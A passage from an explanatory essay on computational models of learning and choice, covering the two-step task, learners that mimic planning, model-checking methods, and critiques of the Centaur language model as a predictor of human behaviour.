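The model-based learner makes the same adjustment to the value of the screen, then works out the value of each first choice from the map:

value of A = 0.7 × value of blue + 0.3 × value of pink

If all the values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and a reward counts as 1, winning on the pink screen raises the model-free value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The model-based learner raises the pink screen's value to 0.75, which makes A worth 0.575 and B worth 0.675.

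| After choosing A | Model-free: A's lead over B | Model-based: A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue screen (common), reward | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Blue screen (common), no reward | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Pink screen (rare), reward | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Pink screen (rare), no reward | −0.25 | +0.10 |

Researchers look at how often people repeat their first choice after each of these four outcomes. A reward should make model-free learners more likely to repeat it, whichever screen they reached. Model-based learners should be more likely to repeat a rewarded choice after a common transition, but less likely after a rare one. This interaction between reward and transition became the standard signature of planning.

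People usually show both patterns, so researchers fit a model that mixes the two values:

value = *w* × model-based value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

The weight *w* is 1 for pure planning and 0 for purely model-free choice. The usual interpretation is that people have both systems and that *w* measures the balance between them.

### A model-free learner with the signature of planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, tested this reasoning on simulated learners, whose methods they knew because they had programmed them. They first checked whether planning won more rewards, and in the original task it did not. With the best settings for each, the model-based learner won on 55.7 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8 percent. A learner that made its first choice at random did about as well. Kool and colleagues also found no benefit from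 planning across a wide range of settings.

This matters most for research on animals, which tend to give up on a complicated strategy if it brings them little reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified version in which planning increases reward. The common transition happens 80 percent of the time, each screen offers only one option, and one screen gives a reward 80 percent of the time while the other does so 20 percent of the time. The screens swap these chances every 50 trials. The model-based learner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 percent. This gap is large, given that always making the better first choice would win on only 68 percent of trials on average.

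But in this version the model-free learner also showed the signature of planning. It was more likely to repeat a rewarded choice if the transition had been common, even though it did not track transitions.

This happens because the four outcomes tend to follow different kinds of choice. Suppose the learner picks the better symbol, the one that usually leads to the better screen, on 75 percent of trials. The table shows how often each outcome follows a better or worse choice, and the share of trials with that outcome in which the learner had chosen the better symbol.

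| Outcome | After the better choice | After the worse choice | Better choice, given this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, reward | 64% | 16% | 92% |
| Common, no reward | 16% | 64% | 43% |
| Rare, reward | 4% | 16% | 43% |
| Rare, no reward | 16% | 4% | 92% |

A model-free learner usually chooses the better symbol when it already values that symbol much more than the other. It chooses the worse one mainly when the two values are close or when it is choosing at random. The trials in the first and last rows therefore tend to begin with a strong preference for the chosen symbol. An outcome changes that preference by the same amount whichever transition occurred, so the learner is still more likely to repeat its choice after those trials than after others with the same reward.

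Researchers can correct for this by including in the statistical analysis whether the previous choice was the better one. When Akam and colleagues did this, the false signature disappeared from the model-free learner, while the model-based learner's signature shrank by about a third but was still clear. The correction may require more data, because being right and the signature of planning tend to go together, so their effects are harder to separate. It also has to suit the task. In a version where the chances of winning drifted, it removed the false signature completely only when it took account of how much better one screen was than the other.

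In the original task, transitions and rewards are so unpredictable that the false signature of planning is tiny, and Akam and colleagues did not think it cast doubt on earlier studies of people. But researchers often modify the task, and *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise found that fairly small changes can make purely model-free learners look like planners.

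### Two more learners that pass as planners

Akam and colleagues described two learners that show the signature of planning even in the corrected analysis, although neither works out where its choice will lead.

One model-free learner uses the last reward and its location as a cue. Through ordinary model-free learning, it learns which symbol is rewarded most often after each of four events: a win on blue, a loss on blue, a win on pink and a loss on pink. It ends up with a fixed habit of choosing A after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and B otherwise. The habit works equally well when the screens swap their chances of reward, so the learner never has to revise it. In the simplified task, it can win more often than the ordinary model-free learners. It can be distinguished from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials.

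The other learner is harder to detect. It estimates which screen is currently better. If it starts undecided and then wins on the blue screen, the probability that blue is better rises to 80 percent. Allowing for a 2 percent chance that the screens have just swapped lowers this to 79 percent, and a second win on blue raises it to 94. If it then loses once on blue, the probability falls to about 74 percent. The learner that relies on the last reward would now switch to B, but this one will probably stick with A, because it usually chooses A when blue is probably better. Its choices looked very similar to the planner's, and it won about as often.

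Akam and colleagues reserve the term "model-based" for learners that predict what will follow from an action. They agree that this learner's beliefs about hidden states give it a sort of map, but it just has a rule that links each belief to a choice, so they don't call it model-based.

They doubted that such learners explain most of the results from people, who usually do only about 200 trials and have had the task explained to them. But animals often train long enough that they could discover the shortcuts. One solution is to change the task so that A and B sometimes swap the screens they usually lead to. A win on blue then no longer means that A is the better choice, so a fixed rule for choosing a symbol based on which screen is better will fail.

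### Planners with the wrong map

A planner can also be mistaken for a partly model-free learner. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they were studying habits with a two-step task when they found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that people must have misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story. To their surprise, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

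The stories involved magic carpets or spaceships and explained why a trip sometimes ended in the wrong place. Transitions and rewards had the same probabilities as in Daw's task. In a conference poster, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) compared the weight on planning, *w*, across studies. The median was 0.39 for the 17 people in Daw's original study and 0.27 for 206 people in a replication by Kool and colleagues. For the 45 people who heard one of the stories, it was 0.76 with the magic carpet and 0.79 with the spaceship. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that people who understand the task make mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

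They also simulated planners built on mistaken assumptions about the task. One treated a certain first-step symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned a lot from common transitions (learning rate 0.8) but little from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought the rare ones were flukes. Both planned every choice, but the standard analyses classified them as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

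In the earlier example, if the second planner chooses A and wins on the blue screen, the value of blue rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and A leads B by 0.16. If it wins on the pink screen, the value of pink rises only to 0.6 and A trails B by 0.04. Losses have the opposite effects. On average, then, a reward makes this planner more likely to repeat its choice, just as it does for a model-free learner. A true mixture of the two learners in the first table, with *w* at about 0.81, would produce leads in the same proportions. If the mixture is also slightly more sensitive to differences in value, a researcher could not distinguish it from the planner using these four outcomes.

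Some of the data suggest that people plan with a mistaken model of the task. In the spaceship version, different pictures at the first step could mean the same thing. A model-free learner attaches value to the particular picture it chose, so a reward should have less effect when the pictures change. The effect was about the same, which fits a planner with a mistaken model better than a model-free learner.

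The larger claim, that good instructions remove model-free learning, is less secure. When other researchers gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people, the results again looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Excluding participants who failed questions about the task made no real difference. Someone could pass the questions and still pay too little attention to rare transitions, but the claim becomes hard to test if every sign of model-free learning counts as a hidden misunderstanding.

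### Habits made of sequences

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine had already proposed another way for planners to look model-free. People decide once to tie their shoelaces, and the individual movements follow automatically. In the two-step task, they might also choose "left, then left" as a single sequence and carry it out without noticing which screen they reach.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain why these packages make choices look habitual. In the original task, every win ends with the same picture of money. Someone who chose "left, then left" and won after a rare transition would learn only that this package had led to money, and would be more likely to choose it again. Their first choice would therefore follow the model-free pattern, even though they had planned it by comparing the likely results of each package.

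Morris and Cushman changed the rewards to separate the two explanations. Each second-step option was now worth between −5 and 5 points, and the final screen showed which option had earned the points. Tracking the chance of each possible score after each option would take 44 probabilities, so it is easier to remember what each of the four options is currently worth. After a rare transition to a good option, a planner who does this will realise that a package beginning with the other first choice is more likely to lead back to it. In simulations of 1,000 learners of each kind, planners who used packages showed the model-free pattern in the original task but not in the new one.

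The 96 people in the experiment still showed the signature of model-free learning. They also showed the signature of planning and signs that they used packages of actions. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when they had reached a different screen, and they made that second choice faster. Morris and Cushman concluded that people use both packages and model-free learning.

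The experiment makes it unlikely that packages explain all of the apparent habit, if people remembered the options as Morris and Cushman assumed. But a planner who learned too little from rare transitions would also show the model-free pattern with graded points. Participants heard a story about spaceships and did 25 practice trials, which should have reduced misunderstandings, but the analysis could not detect any that remained.

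### Working memory plus habit

All of these explanations keep the idea that people learn how valuable their options are. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model*, questions whether the slow, habitual part of learning involves values at all. The evidence came from seven data sets with 594 people in total. In six of them, people learned which of three keys went with each picture. They saw each picture 10 to 15 times, always with truthful feedback. Each block had two to six pictures, so that some blocks would fit easily in working memory, which holds a few items for a short time, and others would overload it.

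Earlier models explained the results by combining working memory with model-free value learning. Working memory can store information after a single trial but soon loses it, while value learning is slow but has lasting effects. If a person's working memory holds three pictures, it has half as much influence in a block of six pictures as in a block of three, and value learning makes up the difference.

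Collins tested this explanation by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. A value learner should avoid a wrong key more strongly the more often it has failed, so people's mistakes should usually be with the wrong key they have tried less often. This was true when there were few pictures. In four of the five data sets that included blocks of six pictures, people in those blocks no longer seemed to avoid the key they had got wrong more often. In two data sets, their late mistakes in large blocks were more often repeats of the same wrong key. The mixtures with value learning reproduced the learning curves but predicted that people would keep avoiding their earlier mistakes.

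Making the value learner ignore mistakes didn't fix this, because working memory still contributes something in large blocks and would steer people away from the wrong keys. The model needed another process to counter that effect. In the best-fitting model, the slow process strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key, right or wrong. If the strength starts at a third and the learning rate is 0.1, three wrong presses raise it to 0.40, 0.46 and then 0.51. In a value learner that learns from mistakes, they would lower it to 0.30, 0.27 and then 0.24.

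On its own, this habit learns nothing useful, since it repeats whatever the person has done. But working memory makes people choose the right key more often, and habit then strengthens that choice. Collins simulated this in a simpler task with two options, one of which was rewarded more often. Without help from memory, the habit process chose at chance. When a crude memory of the last outcome for each option had half the influence on choices, the habit process came to favour the better option, much as a value learner would. Researchers cannot tell the two apart in most such tasks, because with only one wrong option they cannot see which mistakes people repeat. The first step of Daw's task also has only two options.

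The same combination of memory and habit also performed best in the seventh data set, where the feedback was sometimes misleading. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* provides similar evidence from a task with four options. It describes a computer-generated model that seemed to adjust the value of the chosen option gradually. A simplified version showed that the model could instead replace the old value with the latest reward, as a short-term memory would. But the values of the options people had not chosen did change gradually.

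Collins does not claim to rule out slow value learning. A model that combines working memory, habit and value learning could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fit worse after AIC's penalty for extra parameters. Other tasks might show value learning more clearly. The working-memory process also learns from reward, and for the seventh data set Collins described it with much the same equation as a value learner, plus forgetting. So the disagreement is partly about whether a fast, forgetful process that tracks rewards should count as what earlier researchers meant by value learning.

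### Two checks on a winning model

Modellers have two main ways to guard against mistakes like these. The first is model recovery, the test that Mack and colleagues ran on simulated brain activity. If the analysis often misclassifies a simulated planner as the learner that estimates the better screen, then a better fit of that learner to real data is weak evidence against planning.

Akam and colleagues ran a recovery test of this kind, and the learner that had produced each set of simulated data also fitted it best. But each simulated session had 10,000 trials, about 50 times as many as a person usually does, and the differences in fit were small. Recovery tests are more informative when the simulations are the same size as the real experiment. Collins also used recovery to choose a scoring rule, and picked AIC because BIC, a common alternative, penalised complex models of this task too heavily.

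The second check is to run the winning model by itself and see what it does. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that researchers need to simulate models as well as compare their fits, to find out whether any can be ruled out. A model can have the best score of those tested and still fail to produce the effect it was supposed to explain.

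This can happen because researchers usually give the model the person's actual choices up to each trial when they calculate its fit. Suppose someone learns which of two options is better and repeats their last choice on 90 of 100 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat with probability 0.9 fits these choices far better than random guessing does. But when the model generates its own choices, it is as likely to repeat a bad option as a good one, so it never learns which is better.

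Collins's mixtures of working memory and value learning failed this check because they reproduced the learning curves but not the mistakes. Feher da Silva and Hare also found a mismatch when they simulated the standard mixture of planning and model-free learning with the settings that best fit their data. The effects of the previous four trials on the model's choices differed substantially from their effects on people's choices.

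Both checks can only assess the models that researchers think to include. A recovery test in the simplified two-step task, with only the planner and the ordinary model-free learner as candidates, might identify the right one every time. But if a real animal worked by estimating which screen was better, the planner would win, because it fitted data from that kind of learner better than the model-free learners did. The simulation check wouldn't expose the error, since the planner produces the signature the animal shows. Researchers can add more candidates, including the language model Centaur, which has been fitted to this task, but there may always be another that nobody has thought of.

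Measuring more than choices can reveal that the candidate explanations are incomplete. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports that people's mouse movements showed that they knew which symbol led where, even when their choices looked model-free. A model that explained their choices without this knowledge would have been wrong about what they knew, even if it had predicted every choice correctly.

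## Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in many kinds of experiment, including the two-step task. Binz and colleagues saw it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, the goal Newell had set for psychology. But they trained it only to match people's choices, so it is a good test of how much even a very broad fit can reveal about how people make them.

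### Psychology experiments as text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. Binz and colleagues wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments in English. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. One transcript starts with instructions to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then lists every choice and its result. The participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0, then pressed B again and got 1.

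The researchers then fine-tuned Llama, which means that they continued its training on these transcripts. They left the original numbers unchanged and added small adapters to the model's layers. If *X* is the input to a layer and *W* is its original grid of numbers, the layer's output becomes

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are two narrow grids and *α* sets how much they count. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. The new grids are only eight numbers wide, so together they contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the total. Training took about five days on one processor. It adjusted the adapters to make people's actual choices more probable, and the rest of the text did not count towards the score.

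### Where the better fit comes from

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. They compared it with Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology, including an exemplar model of categories and several models of learning from reward. They scored the models by average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and the specialised models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

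The comparison was not quite even, because each specialised model used one set of parameter values for everyone, while Centaur's input could include a person's session up to the current choice. If someone nearly always picks the option on the left, Centaur can adjust after a few trials, but a specialised model may be unable to.

A check by Binz and colleagues suggests that Centaur's lead over specialised models in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later rewards, depends on using the person's other answers. For each experiment they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get if each answer depended only on the current question and chance. Centaur scored well above the ceiling because it was also using the other answers. When it had to predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models. Using the other answers is legitimate,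 since a complete theory should explain why a person's answers are related. But Centaur's lead in these two experiments does not show that it has a better account of how people weigh up a gamble or a delay.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from Psych-101:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
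| Reward task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first two results are impressive, although the specialised models had to use parameter values from the most similar experiment in the training data. The third is harder to judge. Its questions were based on an American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. Giving each of five answers equal probability would score 1.61, so if the study kept all five, Centaur improved on Llama but predicted people's answers no better than even guessing would. Centaur also fit better than Llama in six other experiments, but in one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

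The researchers then let Centaur generate its own choices, the simulation check that Palminteri and colleagues recommend. In a task with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like planning, some like model-free learning and some like a mixture, as people's runs do. This is good evidence that Centaur can imitate a varied group of participants, at least in familiar tasks. It is weaker evidence about how either Centaur or people choose, because planners with a mistaken model of the task can also look partly model-free.

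### Response times and brain activity

People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, a regularity called Hick's law. Binz and colleagues calculated how uncertain Centaur's predictions were on nearly four million trials and used this to predict people's response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times when it used Centaur's uncertainty, 75 percent when it used Llama's, and 77 percent when it used that of the specialised models.

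Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the uncertainty comes entirely from the choice probabilities, so a model that predicts choices well should predict response times well too. The result is still useful for forecasting, but the link to response times comes from Hick's law, not from any steps inside Centaur. Centaur's running time depends on the hardware, not on how hard people find the choice. In the diffusion model, by contrast, the process that makes the decision also determines the response time.

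Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with the brain, using scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region to predict activity from the numbers inside Centaur, and tested each one on scans they had held back. Centaur's numbers predicted activity better than Llama's did, and much better than those of a conventional cognitive model. They concluded that fine-tuning on behaviour had brought Centaur's internal representations closer to human brain activity. The benefit was much smaller in scans of five people reading sentences, where fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.007.

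The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and people had pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's success at predicting choices may explain this. A system that can predict which button someone will press has useful information about the area that moves the finger, however it makes the prediction. The motor cortex result fits well with the more general argument of Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, that the match reflects what the task requires of both systems and provides no evidence about the brain's algorithm.

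### Choosing between two products

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to help build a simpler model. In the experiment they chose, people decide between two products that four experts have rated as good (1) or bad (0). The experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The original study considered three strategies, each of which multiplies the ratings by a set of weights and adds up the results. The table shows their results for a case where the best expert likes only product A, the next two like only product B and the last likes both.

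| Strategy | Weights for the four experts | Product A (1, 0, 0, 1) | Product B (0, 1, 1, 1) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | B |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 | A |

"Take the best" follows the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. The weights achieve this because each is larger than all the later ones put together. If *S*_A and *S*_B are the totals for the two products, every strategy gives

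probability of choosing A = exp(*βS*_A) / [exp(*βS*_A) + exp(*βS*_B)]

where *β* measures how consistently the person follows the strategy.

Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and prompted it to explain people's choices. One explanation it generated was that people count the good ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fit better than the three original strategies, but its AIC of 181.7 was still far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

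They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions were furthest ahead of the new model's. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert, like product A in the table. The new model favours B in such cases because there is no tie. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

score = *σ* × (take-the-best total) + (1 − *σ*) × (equal-weighting total)

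With *σ* at 0.9, product A scores 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21 and product B scores 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.09, so the model predicts a slight preference for A. The blend's AIC was 71.7.

This method, called scientific regret minimisation, helps modellers work out why a model mispredicts a choice. People are inconsistent, so the model may be wrong or the person may have chosen at random. If another system can predict the choice, it was probably not random, and the simpler model is missing something. Researchers normally need a very large data set from the same experiment to train that other system. Here they had fewer than 100 participants, but Centaur was ready to use. Centaur only has to predict well, not work like a person, because the explanation comes from the simpler model. The blend still needs testing on new participants, because the researchers seem to have found the pattern in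 the same data they used to score it.

The result also shows that two very different systems, a network with 70 billion parameters and a formula with two adjustable parameters per person, can fit the same choices. Their AIC scores differ by 0.8, which is negligible.

Even the formula fits more than one strategy. It blends two heuristics, each a weighted sum of the ratings, and a blend of two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. With *σ* at 0.9, the blend gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. Someone who used neither heuristic and just added up the ratings with these weights would choose A or B with exactly the same probabilities. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine heuristics instead of using weighted adding, but the data are evidence only against weighted adding with the original weights.

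### Taking away the instructions

Several researchers have changed the text Centaur reads to find out what its predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025) report in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the specialised models did.

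Liu and Ding thought that Centaur might have worked out the missing information from the rest of the text, so they went further. They used the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. In one, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn which trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding tested three changes:

- **No instructions:** Centaur saw only the record of the trials, including each tree, choice and reward.
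- **Choices only:** it saw nothing except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
- **Misleading instructions:** the text told it to answer J every time, whatever else it read, and the record of the trials followed as usual.

With no instructions or misleading ones, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two. With choices only, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. On every task, though, Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the original instructions than under any of the three changes. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

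The choices-only result is the most revealing because Centaur's input included no trees or rewards. It must have used patterns in the key presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, rather than learning which trees grow well. Those patterns are part of how people behave, so using them improves prediction. But if they are enough to beat a specialised model of learning, beating that model is not good evidence that Centaur has captured how people learn.

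The other two changes are weaker tests of understanding. Without instructions, a person could also work out much of the task from the record of the trials. And Centaur was meant to predict what a participant did. When the instruction is to press J every time but the record shows the participant pressing other keys, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction. A stricter test would also give the new instruction to real participants and check whether Centaur predicts how they respond.

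Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the people it is compared with can be given different tasks. In one experiment, people had to press a button quickly when they saw one colour and do nothing when they saw another, while Centaur only reads sentences saying which colour appeared. They suggest giving people the written version too. If people behaved differently on it, Centaur would be matching behaviour from a task it had never done.

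### Recalling 256 digits

In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, an article in The New York Times, Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for cases where Centaur did not behave like a human subject. According to a news report quoted in *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), their findings included that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to give response times of 1 millisecond.

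Both results are evidence that Centaur generalises badly outside the range of its training data. Digit recall was one of the tasks in which it had beaten a specialised model, but according to University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the dispute, the test used lists of a certain length. Its good fit there did not mean it had learned why people forget longer lists.

The digit result is also evidence about mechanism. Llama can use all the text in its input, up to a very large limit, so it doesn't have to hold a few digits in a small, fading memory. Fine-tuning may have led Centaur to reproduce people's mistakes on lists of familiar length, but apparently without giving it the memory limit that causes those mistakes in people.

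The response times Centaur predicts are less informative about mechanism. Some transcripts in Psych-101 include response times, and Centaur predicts them as it predicts any other text. When it outputs "1 millisecond", it makes a bad prediction about people, but the number does not show how long Centaur's own processing took.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects psychologists use to choose between theories. Bowers and colleagues do consider Psych-101 a valuable resource.

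### Matching Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's fit to the two-step task was unremarkable. They asked five general-purpose language models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1, to make 300 decisions that a person had also made. None had been fine-tuned on Psych-101, but each could consult a file about the task. The researchers put every decision to each model 150 times and counted how often its answer matched the person's. The average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's published 0.51 on the magic-carpet version and 0.61 for the specialised model.

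These scores are less impressive than they look because the file listed which options would be rewarded on each trial, which human participants did not know when they chose. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.69, about what guessing would score. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that their method of estimating probabilities differs from the one used for Centaur. The experiment illustrates that a system can score well by using information people don't have, but it does not show that an ordinary language model predicts people as well as Centaur does under the same conditions.

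They ran a similar test with brain activity. They gave language models an example of average activity in 14 brain regions, then asked them to produce 14 values for each decision. The correlation with the human values averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, while Centaur's best was about 0.37. The two figures measure different things, because Centaur's score depended on predicting how activity varied within each region, while the other correlation can be high even if a program produces the same values every time. Suppose three regions have activity levels of 9, 5 and 1 on one trial and 8, 6 and 1 on the next. A program that always outputs 9, 5 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with the second trial, although it has predicted none of the change.

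Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly reproduced the example. Their result is a good reason to distrust high correlations across regions, but it does not refute Centaur's own result or resolve the doubt that the motor cortex finding raises about what that result means.

They also scored Centaur against four requirements for doing the two-step task as people do. They judged that it can keep information available between a choice and its outcome, but that it fails the other three requirements. It does not update its stored values after each reward, does not explicitly combine the map with the value of each screen, and has no human-like memory limit. The first two failures depend on the standard theory that people mix model-free learning with planning. If Hare and Feher da Silva are right that people mostly plan, or Collins is right that the slow process is habit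 without values, then people would not meet all the requirements either. The missing memory limit is a more certain difference from people, and the digit test supports it.

### When does behaving alike mean working alike?

Before Centaur existed, Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analysed how researchers reason from a neural network's success to conclusions about people. They found that the reasoning often takes this form:

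1. If a model's behaviour or internal activity correlates with people's, the model does what people do.
2. This model's behaviour or internal activity correlates with people's.
3. Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false if "does what people do" includes using the same mechanism. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that behave identically, like the odd-even boxes, although one contains cogs and the other a microchip.

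If a model works as people do, it should plausibly behave as they do. But concluding from similar behaviour that the model works as people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that a clock is clockwork because it tells the time and clockwork clocks tell the time.

The reversed premise does let us draw a conclusion when a model fails to behave like people. If a model that worked like people would behave like them, then a model that behaves differently does not work like people. Guest and Martin note that researchers seldom draw this conclusion. When a network mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually try to improve the network instead of rejecting it as a model of vision. Centaur's recall of 256 digits is also a failure to behave like people. If the test was a fair equivalent of the human one, we can conclude that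 Centaur's memory does not work like a person's.

Successes can still be evidence of a shared mechanism, although they cannot prove it. Guest and Martin allow arguments by analogy when background facts support them. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, we can expect other samples to do the same, because they are the same substance. We cannot expect this of wax, which varies in composition. To draw conclusions about a brain from a network, we would need independent reasons to think that the two are alike in the relevant way.

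They also accept inference to the best explanation, as long as there are good explanations to choose from. Such an inference has the same logical form as the fallacy, so its strength depends on how likely the rival explanations were to fit the same data. Suppose we give a model a 10 percent chance of working as people do, and a 90 percent chance of fitting the data if it does. A good fit raises the chance that it works as people do to 50 percent if a model that works differently would fit 10 percent of the time, but to only 11 percent if such a model would fit 80 percent of the time. Centaur seems closer to the second case, since its creators trained a very flexible network to match human choices.

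### Prediction as a goal

Binz and colleagues described turning Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition as the next step. They did not claim that people think as Centaur does, though Orr and colleagues note that an earlier draft made stronger claims. The remaining dispute is whether predicting behaviour this well is progress towards such a theory.

Orr and colleagues think Centaur lacks the fixed parts that gave Newell's argument from breadth its force. Theories such as ACT-R rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to remember things better as more time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn these patterns as easily as real ones if they appeared in its training data. Fine-tuning Llama on invented data with these patterns would test this directly.

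They also point out that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. This exaggerates the problem a little, because fine-tuning adjusted only the adapters, which have about ten parameters per choice. Their stronger point is that nobody would know what to conclude if Centaur failed. The fault could lie with the training data, the training method, the network's design or any of its parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind.

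The main defence is that prediction can be worthwhile in itself. Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator of human participants need not explain anything, just as AlphaFold accurately predicts the structures of proteins without modelling how they fold. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them, for instance to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. Orr and colleagues also recommend developing it for practical prediction, without requiring it to explain cognition.

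This defence does not answer all the criticisms. A researcher trying out a new experiment needs predictions for conditions that nobody has tested, which is where Centaur's recall of digits went wrong. The failures that Bowers and colleagues found therefore matter even to someone with no interest in mechanisms. Musslick does not think Centaur is a reliable simulator yet.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They use Centaur to illustrate how breadth can strengthen a claim, since a model is less likely to fit many related effects by chance than to fit one. But they think a single successful model shows at most that an explanation is possible. To learn which features matter, researchers have to build several versions of the model and see which ones no longer reproduce the human pattern.

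Binz and colleagues made one such comparison by training a smaller version, Minitaur, in the same way from a model with 8 billion parameters. It predicted familiar kinds of experiment well but generalised less reliably to new ones. This suggests that the larger base model helps with generalisation, though it doesn't show which of its processes are responsible. They also propose using Psych-101 to train networks from scratch with different kinds of memory. Suppose the training data contained no long lists, and only the networks with limited memory later forgot such lists as people do. That would be better evidence about human memory than a closer fit to lists the networks had already seen.

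## Neural networks whose workings can be inspected

When two models fit people's behaviour equally well, researchers usually cannot check directly which one is right. With an artificial neural network, they can check a model against the real mechanism. A network is a program made of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Researchers can record all these numbers, change any of them and run the network again. They can therefore test whether the network's behaviour would have led them to its real mechanism, and whether looking inside answers the questions that behaviour leaves open.

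### Which network made these choices?

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a common way of comparing vision networks with people. The human data came from an odd-one-out task, in which a person saw three photographs of objects on each trial and picked the one that least resembled the other two. The study used 4.5 million of these choices, covering 1,854 photographs.

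A vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. To measure how similar two photographs are to the network, researchers multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. A photograph is more likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar:

probability that *a* is the odd one out = exp(*S*_bc/*T*) / [exp(*S*_ab/*T*) + exp(*S*_ac/*T*) + exp(*S*_bc/*T*)]

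Here *S*_bc is the similarity between photographs *b* and *c*, and *T* sets how random the choices are.

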